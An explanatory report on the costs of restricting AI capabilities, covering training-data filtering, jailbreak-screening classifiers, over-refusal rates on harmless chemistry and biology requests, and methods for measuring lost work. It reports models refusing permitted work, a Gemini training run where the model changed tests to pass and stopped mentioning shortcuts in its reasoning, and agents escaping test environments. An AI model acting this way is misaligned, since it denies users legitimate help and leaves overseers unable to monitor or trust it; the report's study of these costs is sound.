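Anthropic tested a filter that removes text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's training data. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reported that the filter cut a model's score on a test of harmful knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. The model did not get significantly worse at general knowledge, coding or prose. Stricter settings removed more harmful knowledge but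 also made the model worse, mainly at ordinary chemistry and biology.

Removing individual tokens instead of whole documents can reduce this damage. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. It performed slightly worse in biology and not measurably worse in more distant subjects. When asked medical questions, the filtered models produced statements like "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria", which shows what users would lose if a developer defined a dangerous subject too broadly.

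Shilov and colleagues instead stored the unwanted knowledge in a separate part of the model and then deleted that part. In a small model trained on Wikipedia, this removed knowledge of biology with less damage to other knowledge than filtering did, but it slowed general learning by 6%. A similar slowdown in a $1 billion training run would cost about $60 million to make up, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' filter would cost less than $10 million.

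Filtering also removes the knowledge for every user, including vaccine laboratories. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* points out that serving such users would require a second model, which would be too expensive to train for the largest systems. With the research firm AE Studio, Anthropic tested a model with four removable modules for subjects such as virology and cybersecurity. A single training run produced 16 versions, and removing a module worked about as well as filtering. But the tests measured how well the models predicted text, not how well they did real tasks, and Anthropic has not used the method in its Claude models.

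### Refusals and filters on finished models

Anthropic also screens Claude's conversations with classifiers. *Exstill* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%. That version also increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. On a later model, Anthropic estimated the extra computing at about 1%.

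Screening can also slow a service down. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select conversations for a slower, closer check, which it sometimes runs while the model is answering. This saves the user time, but a harmful answer could go out before the check finishes. OpenAI also monitors its Astra model whenever the model uses tools, and says the computing cost is significant.

The share of harmless requests refused depends heavily on who is asking. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes Anthropic's first version of the classifiers, reports results on chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and GPQA, a much harder one. *BioFirewall* (2026), an outside test, had language models screen 200 biological sequences, half of them stand-ins for toxins and half harmless.

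| Requests | Model or filter | Harmless requests refused or flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Claude traffic | First classifiers | 0.38 points more than without them |
| Ordinary Claude traffic | Later classifiers | 0.05% |
| MMLU chemistry | First classifiers | 1.5% |
| GPQA chemistry | First classifiers | 26% |
| Harmless biological sequences | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% |
| Harmless biological sequences | Claude Opus 4.8 | 18% |
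| Harmless biological sequences | Claude Sonnet 5 | 37% |

The average refusal rate can be very low even when specialists are refused often. Suppose one request in 1,000 concerns advanced chemistry and a filter blocks 26% of those. These refusals add only 0.026 percentage points to the overall rate, but a chemist who makes 20 such requests a day is blocked about five times a day.

Refusals are a particular problem for the biological sequences because screening them is itself a safety measure. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 94 of the 200, counting the stand-ins for toxins, so anyone using it to catch dangerous designs would have to check nearly half the sequences another way. The user could avoid this by switching to Claude Haiku 4.5, which refused none, but would lose some accuracy unless it screens as accurately as the larger models.

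Security researchers could face similar problems, because a request to find a flaw in software looks much the same whether the person wants to fix the flaw or exploit it. None of the tests in the table covers their work.

### Do benchmarks miss the cost?

Low averages are not the only evidence that these restrictions have small costs. The costs of Anthropic's classifiers fell sharply within about a year, and larger classifiers made fewer mistakes on the chemistry questions. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, filtering took little computing and left unrelated test scores unchanged. Many refusals probably delay the user by less than a minute, because the user can rephrase the request or try another model.

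But a benchmark can only detect the loss of an ability the model would otherwise have. *Deep Ignorance* tested small models that were not trained to compete with the best models of that size. They could not have carried out a biology research project even without filtering, so the tests could not show whether filtering would make a stronger model worse at one. Most of the tests also used short questions with known answers. A gap in a model's knowledge might matter more in a long task, where one mistake can spoil the later steps.

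Refusal rates have a different weakness because they count every refusal equally. Suppose a company handles a million harmless requests a day and wrongly refuses 0.05% of them, or 500. If 490 people lose one minute each and the other ten lose an eight-hour working day each, the total is about 88 hours, and those ten people bear about 90% of it. The refusal rate would be the same if all 500 had lost only a minute. Refusal rates also leave out people who stopped asking because they expected a refusal.

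The Italian studies measured people's actual work, but they concern the loss of a whole service, so they cannot show what people lose from a narrow filter. Published figures on filters and refusals come almost entirely from test questions and counts of blocked requests. AI companies could learn more from their own records, for example by checking whether refused users rephrase, give up or leave. Outsiders usually cannot do this. Companies also reveal little about how they filter training data, and Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, called them "incredibly secretive" in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025).

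## How should the cost of an AI capability restriction be forecast and then measured?

Regulators and AI companies could measure the cost of restrictions much better than they do now, using some methods from the studies of insurance, lending and hiring. But an AI developer that has to block a capability differs from an insurer that can no longer use a variable, so some of the lessons do not apply.

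### What carries over from the older bans

Transfers and losses still need separate figures. Suppose a regulator makes one company's chatbot stop giving tax advice, and 1,000 customers move their £20-a-month subscriptions to a rival. The company loses £240,000 a year in revenue and the rival gains it, so this is mostly a transfer. If the rival's chatbot is worse and each customer spends an extra hour a month on tax, at £30 an hour, society loses £360,000 worth of time a year. A forecast based on the first company's accounts would count the lost revenue but not the customers' time.

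Forecasters also need to estimate what people will do when a restriction blocks a task. If they make the common assumption that nobody changes their behaviour, they will treat every blocked task as left undone, and so overstate both the cost to honest users and the harm the restriction prevents.

Some people will act before the rule starts, as men did when they bought annuities ahead of the EU gender ban. Users can download a model while it is still available or hurry to finish work that needs it. Comparing the weeks just before and after the rule starts would therefore be misleading.

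Finally, someone has to write the forecast down, with numbers for a quantity that a later study can measure.

### What does not carry over

Adverse selection can occur only in a market where buyers know something about the cost of serving them that the seller does not know or cannot use. Refusing to answer a chemist's question does not make a chatbot company lose money on its other customers, so there is no reason to forecast a death spiral. The exception is a limit on how insurers or lenders use AI, such as Colorado's, which could drive away low-risk customers as a ban on a predictive variable can.

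AI also changes much faster than drivers do. A restriction has no cost to users while no model can do the blocked task, but the cost may be large after the next release. The cost can also fall, as it did with Anthropic's classifiers. An estimate therefore needs to include the date and the model it applies to.

The EU gender ban covered every insurer in the EU, so drivers could not easily find one that still priced by sex. AI users can often switch to a foreign service or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Within days of Italy's block on ChatGPT, Italians were looking for ways around it. A restriction in one country may therefore put little burden on AI users there because it prevents little of the use it targets.

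The largest difference is how visible the benefit is. Anyone could check whether men and women were getting equal quotes. A restriction on help with biological weapons is meant to prevent an event that may be very unlikely in any one year. Ten years without an attack would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a yearly probability anywhere from zero to 26%, because an event with a 26% chance each year would still have about a 5% chance of not happening in ten years. Comparing the number of attacks with and without a restriction would therefore show almost nothing about its benefit.

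### Shortcuts that a model stopped mentioning

Proxies have a limited parallel in the training of AI models. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Models sometimes get a high score by taking a shortcut, such as changing the tests their code is supposed to pass. Developers can catch some shortcuts by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to this reasoning.

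Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the model did not take fewer of them. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. According to further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the 61% refers to how often the model used words related to shortcuts, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. Counting only the words would therefore have wrongly suggested a large improvement. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46.

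In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the wording stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall. But this was one small run, and Google did not use it for any released model. The mechanism also differs from an insurer's use of proxies, because the training changed the model's behaviour, whereas an insurer relies on a correlation that already exists.

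The finding is still a warning for anyone measuring a restriction, because what a rule directly targets can decline while the activity behind it continues. For example, if a filter flags requests that contain certain words, the number of flagged requests may fall because users have learned to avoid those words.

### Defining the tasks and writing the forecast

Suppose a regulator orders AI developers to block detailed help with laboratory work on viruses. (All figures in this example are invented.) Before the order takes effect, the regulator lists the blocked tasks and the legitimate tasks close to them, such as planning a vaccine study, and estimates who does them. Say 40,000 biologists each use AI models for 400 such tasks a year, or 16 million in total.

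Defining this group matters because an average over all users would hide the effect, just as overall refusal rates hide how often chemists are refused.

The regulator then publishes a forecast with ranges. It might expect the share of tasks completed to fall by 2 to 8 points, and biologists to do between 30% and 70% of the lost work with other tools. If a completed task is worth £100 more than it costs to do, each point is worth £16 million a year. The net fall would then range from 0.6 points, costing about £10 million a year, to 5.6 points, costing about £90 million. Most of that spread comes from uncertainty about task completion, so a small pilot study of completion would be the best way to narrow it.

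A regulator should also state the probability that the result will fall within its forecast range. If it gives 90% ranges for many restrictions, readers can later check whether about nine in ten results fell inside them. Transfers (such as subscriptions that move to a rival) and developers' compliance costs should each be listed on a separate line.

### Keeping a comparison group

The regulator can create a counterfactual by staggering the start of the restriction. It could randomly divide universities and companies into two groups and apply the restriction to one in January and the other in July. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, whereas Italy and France may differ in ways that distort a comparison between them.

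The regulator should assign whole organisations to the restricted and unrestricted groups, because a restricted biologist could otherwise ask an unrestricted colleague for help. The comparison would then understate the losses the restriction will cause once it covers everyone. Both groups also need the same version of the model at the same time, or the results will mix the effect of the restriction with that of a new release. Baseline figures should date from before the restriction is announced.

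The cost depends on whether people finish their work, how well and how quickly, although refusals are easier to count. An analyst can measure this by following a sample of tasks that the biologists listed in advance. Suppose they complete 62 of 100 tasks before the restriction and 58 under it. If they stop submitting ten hard tasks because they expect a refusal, the developer's records will show 58 of 90 completed, or 64%, and the restriction will appear to have helped.

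The analyst should also ask the same people what they used instead, which might be a rival's model, an open-weight model, a colleague or nothing. A developer's own records cannot show this, because they don't cover what users do after they leave.

Australia's first review of its genetic-testing ban comes after about five years, which would be far too late for AI. A better schedule would be to review an AI restriction three months after it starts, then after each major model release and at least once a year. Because both the regulator and the developers have an interest in the answer, the regulator should choose an independent analyst before any results exist and let that person publish without anyone's approval.

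### The example after six months

| Group | Tasks completed before | Tasks completed after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted in January | 62% | 58% | −4 points |
| Not restricted until July | 61% | 62% | +1 point |

The difference-in-differences estimate is

(58 − 62) − (62 − 61) = −5 points

Looking only at the restricted group would show a 4-point fall and miss the 1-point improvement that those biologists would probably also have had without the restriction, perhaps because the models were getting better.

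The 5 points cover only work done with the restricted models. If the biologists do half of the lost work with other tools, the net effect is −2.5 points, or 400,000 tasks a year, worth £40 million. If those tools are slower or worse, the cost is between £40 million and £80 million, which is the cost with no substitutes.

The 5-point fall is also subject to sampling error. With 3,000 tasks in each group before the restriction starts and another 3,000 after, the standard error is about 1.8 points and the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 8.5 points. If other tools replace exactly half of the lost work, the cost is between £12 million and £68 million. Detecting a net effect of 2.5 points with 80% power would take about 12,000 tasks per group in each period. It would take more if a few people did many of the tasks, because one person's results tend to be similar to each other.

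### How much harm would it have to prevent?

Suppose the restriction is meant to prevent an epidemic that would do £10 billion of harm. It breaks even when

cost = reduction in probability × harm

At a cost of £40 million, the restriction breaks even if it lowers the yearly probability by £40 million / £10 billion = 0.004, or 0.4 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.6%. If the probability was 0.3% to begin with, even a perfect restriction would cost more than it saved. Across the confidence interval for the cost, the break-even reduction ranges from 0.12 to 0.68 percentage points.

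People who disagree about the probability of an epidemic may still agree on whether the restriction lowers it by more than 0.4 points, so the calculation can sometimes settle the decision without an agreed probability. The calculation treats a small chance of a huge loss as equal to a certain small loss. Many people would pay extra to avoid a catastrophe, and for them a smaller reduction in probability would justify the restriction.

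Substitutes reduce both the cost and the benefit of a restriction, and who switches to them matters more than the total amount of switching. Suppose that if nobody could switch tools, the restriction would cost £80 million and lower the probability of an attack by 0.6 points, which is worth £60 million. If honest biologists and would-be attackers both switch half the time, the cost falls to £40 million and the benefit to £30 million, so the restriction still isn't worth it. But if biologists switch half the time and attackers only a quarter, the benefit is £45 million, which exceeds the £40 million cost.

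### Is the comparison group safe?

If the blocked help could contribute to an epidemic, leaving some people with access may be too dangerous. In the example, suppose the restriction lowers the yearly probability of an epidemic by exactly 0.4 percentage points and the risk is proportional to the number of users. Leaving half of them unrestricted for six months then adds 0.1 percentage points to the probability, an expected harm of £10 million. A better estimate of the restriction's cost might not be worth that much.

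The regulator could instead stagger the start only among users the developer has vetted. Google's safety report for Gemini 4 Argon already includes a section on "Trusted Access", and a developer with such a scheme could choose at random which approved organisations get access first. The results would hold for those organisations, but perhaps not for a student or a small firm that never applied.

Another option is to compare requests that a filter scores just above its threshold with those just below it, as the study of Chile's deleted defaults compared people on either side of the debt limit. This takes no protection away from anyone, but it measures only the cost of borderline refusals.

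For low-risk restrictions, such as a limit on tax advice, a delayed group raises no such problem. Starting with these restrictions would make sense, because the results would also show how well refusal rates predict lost work.

### Who holds the data, and who analyses it?

AI companies hold most of the records. A company that opposes a rule has a reason to exaggerate its cost, while one that wants to promote its own filter has a reason to understate it. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU can fine a company for refusing a request for information. It is less clear whether the EU could use that power to collect data on users' lost work rather than on safety. A regulator could also pay a panel of biologists to log their tasks across every tool they use, without help from the companies.

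Regulators may also lack the staff for this. The EU's model evaluation unit had 36 people when the EU's new powers began in August 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). An outside analyst would therefore add staff capacity as well as independence.

### Can a measured cost mislead?

Researchers could estimate within a year that the restriction cost £40 million, but they can never observe an epidemic it prevented. Legislators might then repeal a good rule because they have a figure only for its cost. Publishing the break-even point next to the cost would help. Researchers can also measure steps on the way to harm, such as how often testers get past the safeguards, or how much a model helps beginners with a harmless task that requires similar skills. These tests do not give the probability of an epidemic, but they can show that a restriction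 cannot lower that probability, for example because any beginner can get around the restriction.

Supporters of the restriction could make the opposite mistake. If they assume a harm of £10 trillion, the break-even point falls to 0.0004 percentage points, and no evidence could show that a restriction fails to achieve that. The regulator should therefore state the size of the harm in the original forecast, before anyone knows the cost.

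### Rules that could include such a plan

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said on 11 September 2026 that the Commission could do so in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. The investigations could open in December 2026 or January 2027. The EU AI Act exempts research, and legal experts have questioned whether it covers these incidents.

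Article 93 also lets the Commission hold a "structured dialogue" with a developer before requesting any measures. If the developer offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding. The dialogue would be a good time to agree on a forecast, a staggered start and access for an analyst. If the Commission instead withdrew a model across the whole EU on one day, economists would have to rely on users in other countries for comparison, as they did with Italy.

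The Act has review dates too. As it stood in April 2026, *Article 112* required a public report on the whole Act by 2 August 2029 and an assessment of its enforcement by 2 August 2031. Another report, due by 2 August 2028, must address fines, the resources of national authorities, technical standards and the number of firms entering the market. That list does not include the work that users lose. The article also requires the EU's AI Office to develop a method for evaluating levels of risk, which the European Commission took up in its 2026 review, but it does not require a method for evaluating costs. A measurement plan could supply one for the 2029 report if data collection starts well before then.

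*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three US proposals: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to test advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would also require developers to get approval before releasing a model. A regulator could approve a release in stages, starting with organisations chosen at random, and record how much work organisations with and without access complete. If it refused approval, there would be no users to study, and any estimate of the cost would have to come from laboratory tests.

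A White House body called the SI Force has given the developers of the most advanced models until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. The contracts for those audits could also let an independent analyst see records of refusals and abandoned tasks.

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would override state AI laws. If Congress passed that draft, companies would have fewer sets of rules to follow, but economists could no longer compare states with and without a restriction, as they did for community rating, credit checks and ban-the-box laws.
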